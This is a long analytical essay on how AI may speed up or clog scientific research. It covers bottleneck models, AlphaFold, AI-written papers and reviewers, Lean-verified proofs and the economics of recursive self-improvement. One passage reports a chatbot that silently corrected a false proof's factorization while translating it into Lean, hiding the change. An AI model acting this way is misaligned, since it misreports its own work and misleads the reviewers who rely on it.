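| Only thinking, 100 times as fast | 0.2 | 9 | 3 | 12.2 | 2.9 |
| Both at the maximum | 0.2 | 0.4 | 3 | 3.6 | 10 |

In the last row, the 3 fixed months make up 83% of the time that remains. Infinitely fast AI would raise the speed-up only from 10 to 12, but with 6 fixed months instead of 3, the speed-up would fall to about 5.6. A forecaster therefore gains more from measuring the fixed time carefully than from arguing about whether AI will think 100 or 1,000 times as fast.

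The formula is more reliable than the two maximums. Hebenstreit and colleagues derived the maximums from 20 speed-ups reported in 16 publications. The speed-ups fell into two groups, one below 3 times and the other above 10 times for laboratory work and above 50 times for thinking. They used the lower group to estimate that current tools could double the speed of both kinds of work, and the higher group to set the maximums.

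Many of the high figures describe one task under ideal conditions. One, for example, compares the 8 minutes a system took to write an encyclopedia-style article with the 10 to 40 hours that human editors say they need. Counting shipping delays, a robotic protein-engineering project was only 1 to 2 times as fast as the usual approach, and that is the figure to use in the formula. Its developers thought better planning could make it 3 to 6 times as fast, and continuous operation 15 to 50 times.

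### Ranking the stages

The survey of eight biomedical projects lets us rank the stages by how much each one delays the result. The table shows how many times as fast the average 72-month project would go if one stage took no time and the others stayed the same. The last column shows how many researchers thought the assumed maximum speed-up for that stage was too high for their own project, though not everyone answered every question.

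| Stage | Average months | Speed-up of the project if the stage took no time | Researchers who thought the maximum too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | 19.9 | 1.38 | 7 of 8 |
| Publication | 13.6 | 1.23 | 3 of 8 |
| Data analysis | 12.4 | 1.21 | 3 of 8 |
| Writing up | 7.1 | 1.11 | 2 of 8 |
| Interpreting results | 5.9 | 1.09 | 5 of 8 |
| Experimental design | 4.6 | 1.07 | 7 of 7 |
| Hypothesis | 3.8 | 1.05 | 7 of 8 |
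| Literature review | 2.9 | 1.04 | 5 of 8 |
| Ethics approval and permits | 2.3 | 1.03 | 1 of 7 |

Execution ranks first, but it is also one of the stages where the researchers most doubted AI's potential. They were more optimistic about publication and data analysis, which rank next. The order also varies between projects. Execution took the most time, or tied for the most, in five of the eight, and data analysis did in the other three, tying with writing in one. A research leader should therefore make this table for their own projects before deciding where to spend money on AI.

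The survey asked the researchers to imagine AI far more capable than today's and available to everyone, including ethics committees and journal editors. They first saw a summary of published speed-ups, which may have raised their estimates. Even so, nearly all thought the maximums were too high for hypotheses, design and execution.

Their doubts about hypotheses and design hardly affect the calendar. Those two stages together take 8.4 months. If AI made them only 10 times as fast instead of 100, they would take about 25 days instead of 3. The doubt about execution matters far more. Suppose everything else in the average project goes 100 times as fast:

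- With laboratory work 25 times as fast, the project takes 1.3 months, a speed-up of 55.
- With laboratory work twice as fast, it takes 10.5 months, a speed-up of 7.
- With laboratory work unchanged, it takes 20.4 months, a speed-up of 3.5.

Even the speed-up of 55 leaves out fixed waiting times, which the survey did not measure separately. One researcher had to measure an effect three months after an intervention, and a fixed wait of that length in the average project would cut the speed-up from 55 to 17. Three of the eight researchers called biological and physical time limits crucial, while two called them minor or insignificant, probably because their projects involved different amounts of waiting.

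Five of the eight considered the need for people to set strategic direction a minor or insignificant limit. This is some evidence against the idea that research taste will be the last bottleneck, but it comes from very few people, who were imagining a technology none of them had used.

### How much progress a budget buys

The calendar formula describes a project whose contents never change. In practice, a laboratory that saves money on one task can spend it on another. The economist Benjamin Jones models this in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He asks how fast a laboratory can progress if it divides a fixed budget optimally among its tasks.

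The answer depends on three quantities. The automation share, γ, is the fraction of research tasks that machines do. Machines here include microscopes and ordinary computers as well as AI. Machine productivity, M, is how good machines are at those tasks, averaged over all of them. The bottleneck parameter, θ, determines how much a weak task holds back the rest. If r is the output of each task, then

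rate of progress ∝ (average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

This is the ordinary average when θ = 1 and the harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the smallest values, when θ = −1. Suppose a project has two equally important tasks, each with an output of 1, and AI raises one of them to 100. The ordinary average rises to 50.5, but the harmonic mean rises only to 1.98. Amdahl's law also uses a harmonic mean. Jones thinks θ = −1 is about right for the typical research field.

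Now suppose AI makes machines λ times as productive, and also takes over some human tasks, so that people keep only a fraction ρ of the tasks they used to do. If machines used to take a share s of the budget, then

new rate / old rate = [ (s / λ^b) × (1 − ρ(1 − γ)) / γ + ρ(1 − s) ]^(−1/b), with b = θ / (θ − 1)

The first term in the square brackets is the drag from machine tasks, and the second is the drag from human tasks. Making machines better at the tasks they already do shrinks only the first term, and the second shrinks only when machines take over human tasks.

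Wages make up about two-thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries, so Jones often sets s to one-third. With θ = −1, b is 1/2 and the exponent is −2. If machines become infinitely productive but take over no new tasks, the first term disappears and progress becomes (2/3)^(−2) = 2.25 times as fast.

Two gains produce this ceiling. Machine tasks initially cause a third of the drag, so removing that third makes progress 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory can then spend on people the third of its budget that used to go to machines, which makes progress 1.5 times as fast again.

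If infinitely productive machines also take over a quarter of the human tasks, the ceiling rises to 4. If they take over 90%, it rises to 225. To reach a ceiling of 10, they would have to take over about 53%.

Real machines will not be infinitely productive, so the rest of the table uses finite improvements, under the assumption that machines start with half of all research tasks.

| Share of human tasks that machines take over | Machines 10 times as productive | Machines 100 times as productive | Unlimited productivity |
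|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 80% | 9.6 | 27 | 56 |
| 90% | 14 | 59 | 225 |

These multiples measure progress per dollar, so they can't replace the calendar formula. Spending more wouldn't shorten the liver team's twelve weeks.

### Why breadth matters more than brilliance

Suppose a laboratory's machines are already 10 times as productive as before but have taken over no human tasks. If their productivity rises another tenfold, progress goes from 1.7 to 2.0 times the original rate. If they take over half of the human tasks instead, it goes to 4.1 times.

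Making AI better at a single task has diminishing returns because it can save no more than that task costs. Once AI has cut the cost of an analysis from $1,000 to $10, a further hundredfold improvement saves less than $10. Automating another task that still costs $1,000 saves much more. The laboratory can spend the savings on tasks that only people can do.

The gain from automating more tasks also depends on how good machines are at them. If machines took over every human task with their present average advantage over people, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast. If they were barely worth using in place of people, automating every task would not speed up progress at all.

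One-third may also be too high a value for s. Much non-wage spending goes on buildings, materials and instruments that AI can't replace. If AI can improve only half of the tasks that machines do now, unlimited intelligence at those tasks makes progress 1.44 times as fast instead of 2.25.

Jones uses the model to assess Dario Amodei's idea of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". If θ is −1 and people must still do more than half of their current tasks, even an unlimited number of these geniuses would not produce a tenfold acceleration.

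### What AlphaFold changed

AlphaFold lets researchers see what happens when AI becomes very good at one task. Working out a protein's shape used to take months or years of experiments, according to NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*. In July 2021, predictions for hundreds of thousands of proteins suddenly became freely available. Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight* reports that the total later passed 200 million, 1,500 times as many as decades of laboratory work had characterised.

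*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) examines AlphaFold's effect on structural biology, the study of protein shapes. It reports that researchers still determine structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before. That rate should have fallen if AlphaFold had simply replaced experiments, or risen if it had removed the main obstacle to doing them.

After AlphaFold arrived, specialist laboratories hired more biologists to check and interpret its predictions, according to a study by Cavalli that Agrawal and colleagues cite. This fits the bottleneck model, in which a laboratory that saves money on one task spends more on the tasks people still do.

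However, knowledge may have grown faster even though the number of experiments stayed constant. A biologist who needs a protein's shape can often look up a prediction and skip the experiment. Structural biologists may also have moved on to harder proteins, which would keep the count flat while making each result more valuable.

Other evidence is more favourable to AlphaFold. Google DeepMind (2025), which developed it, cites *Impacts of AI in Science*, the Innovation Growth Lab's analysis of 5 million publications, patents and protein structures. In that analysis, researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures, and clinical articles were twice as likely to cite research linked to AlphaFold 2 as to cite typical work in structural biology. Google DeepMind supported the work, but the Innovation Growth Lab says it kept full control of the method and the report.

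The 40% figure may overstate AlphaFold's effect, because the analysis measures associations and the most active laboratories may have been the keenest to adopt a new tool. Even if the figure is accurate, the total could have stayed flat if users were a small part of the field or if other researchers submitted fewer structures. The total is the better measure of a whole field's pace.

The evidence on drug discovery is thinner. Jones argues that AlphaFold alone has not sped up drug design as a whole very much, but he offers no measurement. In notes on a talk by Stein, aritang writes that drug discovery "hasn't visibly moved", but this is weak evidence because it is a listener's summary.

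It may also be too early to tell. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, says that designing a drug takes ten years on average, so a project that began with a prediction from 2021 would probably not have finished yet. AlphaFold therefore supports the bottleneck model for structural biology but doesn't yet show whether the model holds for drugs. Researchers could learn more by comparing proteins that had no known structure before July 2021 with similar proteins that did, and counting how many of each become targets for new drugs in early trials.

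### How the models could be wrong

Both models assume that research will keep needing the same tasks, but work at one stage can replace work at another. If the liver team chooses its hypotheses better, it needs fewer mouse experiments. Hebenstreit and colleagues left this out, along with computer simulations that could replace experiments, because they found such changes too hard to predict.

In the imaginary three-year project, making thinking 100 times as fast cuts the total to 12.2 months, a speed-up of 2.9 times. If better choices also halved the laboratory work, including the waiting, the total would fall to 6.2 months and the speed-up would rise to 5.8 times, without any robots. The table of stages leaves out this possible gain, which is why hypothesis ranks only seventh.

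One reported case may show both effects. A company that used AI to find a drug for pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, said it had a candidate ready for preclinical work after 18 months. Hebenstreit and colleagues say the usual process takes at least five to six years. But this compares one company's account of its own success with an industry norm, so we can't use it to estimate how much time AI would save on average.

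Agrawal and colleagues' model multiplies the productivities of four stages, which leads to a very different forecast from Jones's. If AI makes one stage 100 times as productive, overall productivity rises 100-fold. If overall productivity is instead the harmonic mean of four equal tasks, the same improvement makes progress only 1.33 times as fast.

The gap is smaller in practice because some of the multiplied terms are success rates, which can't exceed 100%. In their model, one term is the chance that a design passes its test. If 1 in 20 designs works today, even a perfect designer can raise this term only twentyfold. That is still far more than 1.33, so better choices could help a field much more than Jones's typical case suggests if most of its attempts fail today, but not if most already succeed.

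Scientists can also rebuild their workflows around AI, which could produce larger gains than speeding up the existing steps one at a time. One of the surveyed researchers thought laboratories waste a lot of effort in how they organise experiments, and expected much of the gain to come from keeping machines busy and coordinating many projects at once. The researcher likened the difference to the one between an old family bookshop and Amazon. Agrawal and colleagues draw a similar lesson from electric power, whose full benefits came only after factories had redesigned their floors.

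New tools can also create new work for people. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall's observation that computers transformed key tasks in particle physics, yet people still do a large share of the important ones. If AI also creates new tasks for people, a forecaster who only crosses tasks off today's list will overestimate the share of tasks that AI automates.

The estimate of θ is another weak point. It comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones, which covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found that θ was negative in every field and about −1 in the median one. But they estimated it from differences between people on research teams, not between machines. Jones thinks the same principles apply to machines. They may not apply fully, because a laboratory can't copy its best scientist, but it can run many copies of an AI system and have some check the others'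 work.

We can see how much this matters by asking what share of human tasks infinitely productive machines would have to take over to make progress ten times as fast.

| θ | Ceiling if machines take over no new tasks | Share of human tasks needed for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.4 | 30% |
| −1 | 2.25 | 53% |
| −2 | 1.8 | 68% |

A tenfold increase requires broad automation in all three cases, but the amount needed varies more than twofold. If θ were zero or positive, the increase would have no ceiling, and exceptional AI performance on a few tasks could be enough.

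Jones argues against such high values. His computer takes a minute to do a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists are not learning about the economy vastly faster than before. A direct test would be to give research teams AI systems of varying quality at different tasks and measure how much their results improve.

All of Jones's multiples also describe the first jump in the rate of progress. If discoveries become harder to make as a field advances, later gains will be smaller.

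### Mathematics, software and medicine

The same AI could have very different effects in different fields. Jones suggests estimating these effects by listing a field's tasks and finding the automation share, which is the share of tasks on which AI produces more correct results per dollar than people do. As an example, he uses PaperBench, a test that splits the work of reproducing 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 small tasks. The best AI system completed 21% of the work in 2025. A current estimate would need newer models, and reproducing a paper leaves out the work of deciding what to study.

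In mathematics, almost every task is thinking, and nobody has to wait for anything to grow. Checking can also be quick, because software can verify every step of a proof written in the formal language Lean. Agrawal and colleagues expect people to keep choosing which conjectures deserve attention and judging whether results are worthwhile. These tasks could become the bottleneck, but the calendar formula puts no limit on how fast the other tasks can go.

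Software research has similarly fast feedback because researchers can test an idea by running the code. Agrawal and colleagues describe machine-learning teams that can run thousands of experiments a day. AI can generate, build and test ideas in this field, which gives it the breadth that Jones's model requires. The remaining limits include the cost of computing and the work of checking whether a better score reflects a real improvement or a program that fits its test data too closely.

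Medicine has rich data for AI to learn from, and researchers have already used AI to find abaucin, a molecule that kills a dangerous species of bacteria. Agrawal and colleagues expect large gains in designing such molecules but warn that clinical testing and regulation may become the bottleneck. If a three-year project has to follow patients for two years, doing everything else instantly would make it only 1.5 times as fast.

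Waiting times also vary widely within medicine. A scientist who studies cells in a dish can get an answer in days, and one who reanalyses old patient records may not have to wait at all. Both projects are closer to software research than to a clinical trial, so a funder should look at how much fixed waiting each project involves rather than its field.

Bottlenecks also appear when an outcome people want depends on progress in several fields. Jones gives the example of longevity, which depends on many organs. If AI made cancer research ten times as fast but left research on heart disease and dementia unchanged, more people would survive cancer and later die of one of the other two.

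## Checking, publishing and absorbing results

Other researchers can rely on a result only after someone has checked it, and they must understand it to build on it. If AI speeds up the earlier stages of research but not these, finished results will pile up waiting to be checked and understood.

Suppose a group can verify 10 results a month and receives 30. The backlog grows by 20 a month, so after a year 240 results are waiting, and a new result has to wait two years for its turn. If the earlier stages get faster and 100 results arrive each month, the group still verifies 10 and the backlog grows by 90 a month.

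Delays start before a group runs out of capacity, because results arrive irregularly and some take much longer to check than others. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue,

average months from arrival to verdict = 1 / (capacity per month − arrivals per month)

If checkers can handle 10 results a month, a verdict takes about 6 days when 5 results arrive a month, one month when 9 arrive, and two months when 9.5 arrive. A research leader who waits until arrivals exceed capacity before adding checkers has therefore acted too late.

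The queue is hardest to shorten where checking requires physical work. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, warn that automated idea generation may just move the backlog to the laboratory. In medicine, AI could even lengthen the queue if it finds treatments for ever narrower groups of patients, because each trial would have fewer possible volunteers and take longer to fill.

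### Machine-written papers and machine reviewers

In computing, AI can already produce whole papers for others to check. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI developed with university researchers. A user names an area of machine learning. The system drafts ideas, then searches the literature and discards any too close to published work. It writes code for a basic version of the experiment, tunes it, runs the main experiments, and removes parts of the method one at a time to see what each contributes. At each step it tries many variants, repairs some that crash, and carries the best one forward. Finally, it writes a conference paper from its notes and plots and sends it to an automated reviewer.

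With the organisers' permission, Lu and colleagues submitted three of these papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that AI had written some of the 43 papers but not which ones. One of the three scored 6, 7 and 6, averaging 6.33, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The other two fell short. The researchers had decided in advance to withdraw all three because the field had no standards for publishing fully automated research.

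People had picked the most promising outputs at each stage, so these scores are weak evidence of the quality of the system's typical paper. The workshop also accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference, and the team judged that none of the three would have met the main conference's standard. But the models behind the system are now more than a year old, and newer ones would probably do better.

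Even mediocre papers take up reviewers' time. If each submission needs three reviews, an author who submits one paper and reviews three others does as much reviewing as their own paper requires. If AI lets the same author submit three papers, someone has to write nine reviews. Narayanan and Kapoor report in *Could AI slow science?* that some AI researchers now write or co-author close to 100 papers a year. In mathematics, the Leiden Declaration of June 2026 warned that AI produces unreliable proofs that are hard to tell from correct ones, which puts reviewers under growing pressure. Hundreds of people have signed the declaration and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, according to *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use* in The Indian Express.

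AI could do some of the reviewing too. The AI Scientist's automated reviewer writes five reviews of a paper, then weighs them and decides whether to accept it. Lu and colleagues tested it on papers from 2025, which its model could not have seen in training, and compared its decisions with the conference's. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers, was 66%. Human reviewers also scored 66% in an earlier experiment that measured how well they agreed with one another.

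The automated reviewer accepted 52% of the papers it should have rejected and rejected 17% of those it should have accepted. For human reviewers, the two rates were reversed, at 17% and 52%. The table applies these rates to an imaginary conference that receives 100 strong papers, first with 200 weak ones and then with 1,000.

| Submissions | Reviewer | Strong papers accepted | Weak papers accepted | Share of accepted papers that are strong |
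|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 strong, 200 weak | Human | 48 | 34 | 59% |
| 100 strong, 200 weak | Automated | 83 | 104 | 44% |
| 100 strong, 1,000 weak | Human | 48 | 170 | 22% |
| 100 strong, 1,000 weak | Automated | 83 | 520 | 14% |

A flood of weak papers lowers the quality of accepted papers in both cases, and the automated reviewer does worse. It might still be useful as a first filter. In the second case, it would throw out 480 weak papers and 17 strong ones, leaving people 603 papers to read instead of 1,100.

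However, these figures measure agreement with other reviewers, who can be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that peer review does not usually cover the code, even when most of the research is in the code. An AI system that imitates peer reviewers would also overlook it.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics should suffer least from this problem, because software can check proofs written in Lean. In August 2026, OpenAI released ten results with Lean proofs and took responsibility for their correctness (*Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*). On 6 October, it released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model and described them as raw research data. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, and OpenAI acknowledged that some of the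 others might be flawed.

The manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that they came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, while experts can need months or years to review a major proof.

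Every step in a Lean proof has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. If Lean accepts a proof that has no gaps or extra assumptions, the theorem as written in Lean is true, so referees no longer have to look for logical errors in the formal proof. But someone still has to check that the Lean version of the theorem means the same as the version in the paper. Lean's acceptance also doesn't show whether the theorem is new or worth knowing.

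A Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the written proof beside it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a false proof of this, which relies on the wrong factorization, (x − 1)(x + 1)², and on the claim that neither factor can be negative, although the first is −1 at x = 0. When they asked the chatbot to translate the proof into Lean, it used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. A reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might trust the false argument.

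They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's most famous proof. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time is a long-standing problem. In September, OpenAI published a proof that it can, along with Lean code. One step in the paper controls a function using four extra derivatives of the input, but the corresponding Lean code uses five and so proves a weaker claim. In another step, the code proves a different bound from the paper's, by a different argument.

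Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem therefore looks likely to be true, but a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the paper can't assume that Lean has checked that step.

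Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program can faithfully translate every possible mathematical text, including the most ambiguous. This does not rule out a tool that works on most real papers.

### What people have found in the 722 manuscripts

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day of releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI revised another 14 to repair proofs, correct arguments or clarify conditions.

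The 17 make up 2.4% of the release. The error rate could be lower, because some of the revisions may have been minor, or higher, because experts may not have read many of the other manuscripts closely. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. To estimate the rate, experts could fully check a random sample of the results that have no Lean proofs. If they found errors in 5 out of 50, the true rate among those results would probably be between 3% and 22%.

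Sutherland has also asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Without them, a mathematician can't judge how much to expect from the model on a new problem. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, he advises that until others can run the model, people should treat as unverified any claims that one agent solved a problem from a single prompt.

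Even a correct proof may be hard to absorb. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University would probably have deleted some of the papers if a stranger had emailed them to him. A colleague of Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Mathematicians traditionally expect authors to understand their own argument, verify it and answer questions about it at seminars. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), by AGMAI, an advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted, points out that AI can now produce arguments that nobody involved understands. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, the group told OpenAI that the advisers' involvement did not validate the results.

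Some results haven't reached the wider field. In late October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics, is sound. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists examine it. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that AGMAI had advised companies not to give selected people priority access. It preferred that companies publish in scientific repositories, include Lean proofs, explain how they chose the problems and pay experts to analyse the results. Early review by a small group may keep errors out of the literature, but it also limits work on the proof to five people.

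Formal proof can therefore reduce the backlog without eliminating it. If Lean fully settled 42% of the 30 results that arrive each month in the earlier example, people would still have about 17 to check, and the backlog would grow by about 7 a month instead of 20. Thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard in October concluded that formal proof should supplement existing practice, according to Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026).

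### More papers and slower progress

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI could slow science even as it increases the number of papers. They compare speeding up production to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the traffic jam. The number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015 without a matching rise in progress. Narayanan and Kapoor call this the production-progress paradox and expect AI to make it worse.

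Scientists can read only so much. Someone who reads 200 papers a year covers a tenth of a field that publishes 2,000, but only a hundredth of one that publishes 20,000. Narayanan and Kapoor cite work by Chu and Evans, who found that in very large fields, attention goes to papers that are already well cited, so it is harder for new ideas to become widely known. Career incentives add to the problem, because universities can count a researcher's papers more easily than they can judge what the papers contributed.

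AI also lets people use methods they don't fully understand. Narayanan and Kapoor found that mistakes in the use of machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. They also cite a review of over 400 papers on using AI to diagnose Covid-19, which found that none had produced a clinically useful tool. Such errors can last for years, partly because others can't check the work. Researchers had promised to share the data and code behind 1,800 biomedical papers, but did not do so for 93% of them.

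A third concern is that AI may produce answers without understanding. For centuries, astronomers predicted the planets' movements accurately with a model that put the Earth at the centre, adding small circles to the orbits whenever the predictions failed. AI could similarly help a field improve its predictions without correcting a wrong theory. Solving problems too quickly can also drive people away from a field. The mathematician William Thurston proved so many important theorems about structures called foliations that students stopped studying the subject, although interesting questions remained.

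The largest studies fit parts of this argument. Hao and colleagues, who linked AI use to more papers on a narrower range of topics, also found that those papers were more likely to solve known problems than to raise new ones. Duede and colleagues, whom Narayanan and Kapoor also cite, found that the number of papers using AI quadrupled across 20 fields between 2012 and 2022. Neither study shows that AI slowed a field down, and most of this evidence predates large language models. The measures of progress can also miss breakthroughs. For example, a measure that uses citations to identify disruptive papers doesn't count AlphaFold as disruptive.

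AI's effect on scientific progress depends largely on why progress slowed. If the easy discoveries are gone and each new one takes more work, AI could help by reducing that work. But if good ideas are going unnoticed because too many papers are published, AI could do harm by adding more. Narayanan and Kapoor think a shortage of easy discoveries explains the slowdown at most partly, because new fields keep opening up with easy discoveries of their own. Researchers could test the second explanation by comparing fields where AI suddenly raised output with similar fields where it did not, and checking whether new papers became less likely to join the most cited.

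One reader of the July 2025 essay objected in a comment that it discusses AI that resembles the language models of its time, while the optimistic forecasts it disputes are about very different future systems. Better models could make fewer coding errors, but they could also write more papers worth reading, which would worsen the shortage of attention unless AI helps people absorb them.

### Using AI to check, repeat and summarise

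AI can help check results as well as produce more of them. Projects such as Black Spatula and YesNoError already use it to look for errors in papers. After Bastounis and colleagues told a chatbot that they doubted one step of the Navier–Stokes proof, it located the mismatch in both the paper and the Lean code in 3 minutes 24 seconds. This is only one case, and they had told it where to look. A fairer test would be to plant known errors in a set of papers and count how many the tool finds and how many false alarms it raises. The tool should preferably run on a different model from the one that wrote the papers, because two copies of the same model may miss the same mistakes.

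AI agents can also repeat analyses when authors share their code and data, and Narayanan and Kapoor have developed benchmarks to encourage this. An agent could rerun the liver team's statistics in minutes and catch a coding error. It couldn't discover that the team had mislabelled its mice, or tell whether the drug works in a new batch of mice, which would still take twelve weeks to test.

Summaries could ease the shortage of attention, but they bring the same errors and omissions as automated literature reviews. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest judging a review tool by whether it saves time, how it affects users' understanding, and whether widespread use would focus a field even more on already famous papers. Developers usually test only whether the tool saves time.

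None of this will happen by itself if researchers earn more credit for new papers than for checking old ones. Narayanan and Kapoor see a possible benefit in papers becoming so easy to produce that universities have to stop counting them. The Harvard mathematicians also called for changes to what universities reward.

### Signs that checking has become the limit

An assessor can watch for four signs, each of which could also have another cause.

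| Sign | What to measure | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Longer queues | Number of results waiting, and months from submission to verdict | Reviewers have less time for reasons unrelated to AI |
| Lower replication rates | Share of a random sample of results that other teams can reproduce | Researchers are testing riskier ideas |
| More retractions | Retractions per 1,000 papers within a fixed time after publication | People are looking harder for errors |
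| More output without more use | How often other groups build on a result, reuse its data or turn it into a product | The results are too recent for anyone to have used them |

Retractions are the hardest of these to interpret. OpenAI's three withdrawals came quickly because many experts were looking at the release, but a field that nobody checks might have no retractions. Replication rates are more reliable if the assessor chooses the sample at random, but they take longer to collect.

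A group can also test directly whether checking limits its output. The group that receives 30 results a month and verifies 10 could move a few people from producing results to checking them as a three-month trial. If it then verifies 15 a month, checking was limiting its output, and it should keep those people on checking.

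## When the research is on AI itself

Unlike most research, AI research speeds up the research that follows it, because a better AI system can write code, propose experiments and analyse results for the project that builds its successor. The successor can then do more of this work, or do it better. By contrast, if the liver team finds a drug that slows scarring, the drug won't help the team run its next study faster.

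People often call this loop recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about what counts. According to METR, some use the term for any such feedback, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to keep growth accelerating, or for AI that improves itself without people. An official who hears that recursive self-improvement has begun should ask which of these the speaker means.

### One speed-up or continuing acceleration

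Suppose an AI company needs 12 months to develop each new model, and a coding tool makes its research twice as fast. If nothing else changes, every later model takes 6 months, and the pace does not keep rising.

AI progress keeps accelerating only if each model speeds up work on the next by more than improvements get harder to find. If each model makes research 1.3 times as fast, and each improvement takes 1.2 times as much work as the one before, development times fall from 12 months to 11.1, 10.2 and 9.4. If the two numbers are swapped, development times rise to 13, 14.1 and 15.3 months, even though each model still speeds up research.

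*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that keeps getting faster without additional researchers or computing power. Progress at a company that doubles its staff and chips every year may also speed up, but it might slow down again once the company's budget stops growing.

### The feedback condition

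Cunningham and colleagues measure progress in AI methods by algorithmic efficiency, A. If a new method reaches the same capability with half the training computation, A doubles. Between 2019 and 2026, better methods cut the time needed to train a model to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700.

Their condition uses elasticities. An elasticity of 0.5 means that 1% more of an input gives 0.5% more output. Four of them matter:

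- **a**, the effect of existing efficiency on the amount of new improvement per year
- **b**, the effect of research effort on that improvement
- **p**, the effect of AI capability on research effort
- **c**, the effect of efficiency on AI capability

The derivation takes four steps.

1. The growth rate of efficiency is the year's improvement divided by A. If A rises by 1%, the growth rate goes up only if the yearly improvement rises by more than 1%.

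2. Higher efficiency affects later improvement directly, through a. In industries from farming to semiconductors, a is well below 1 because ideas get harder to find. Without further help, growth slows unless more people join the research.

3. In AI, efficiency also works through the loop. It raises capability, which raises research effort, which raises improvement. The strength of this path is the product b × p × c.

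4. Growth therefore accelerates if a + b × p × c > 1. Subtracting a from both sides and dividing by 1 − a gives

[b / (1 − a)] × p × c > 1

Researchers can estimate the first factor, the return to research, without knowing a or b separately. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate g_A while research effort grew at g_R, then g_A = a × g_A + b × g_R, so the return to research equals g_A / g_R.

### From the condition to a number

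Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return to research is about 1. Models trained with 1% more computation score about 0.065 ECI points higher, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that 1% more efficiency has the same effect. In their units, c is therefore 6.5. The condition becomes p > 1 / 6.5, so each extra ECI point has to raise research productivity by about 15%.

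At that threshold, each additional point increases research effort by 15%, which eventually increases efficiency by 15% and so adds about one more point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If researchers got no benefit from AI at the start of that period and the fourfold gain from Anthropic's staff poll by the end, their productivity rose by a factor of 4^(1/16), or about 9%, per point. To meet the condition, it would have had to rise by a factor of e^(16/6.5), or about twelvefold, over those 16 points. Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model later estimated a twelvefold gain, but this doesn't show that the company has reached the threshold. The estimate covers only people's work, and the newer model is probably more than 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

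However, the gain per point could have risen recently and still average 9%. Suppose the first 10 points made researchers 1.5 times as productive and the last 6 raised this to 4 times. The average would be the same, but each of the last 6 points would have added about 18%, enough to meet the condition. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing.

### Where the calibration is weakest

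The gain in research effort per point, p, is the least certain number. Nobody has measured it directly, and productivity polls are a poor substitute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest another route through company accounts:

p = γ × (share of research spending that goes on running AI)

Here γ measures how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the same one. Older studies imply a γ of 0.15 to 0.3. To reach the threshold, a company would have to spend about half of its research budget on running AI if γ is 0.3, and all of it if γ is 0.15. No company publishes this share. It is probably still low but rising quickly, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

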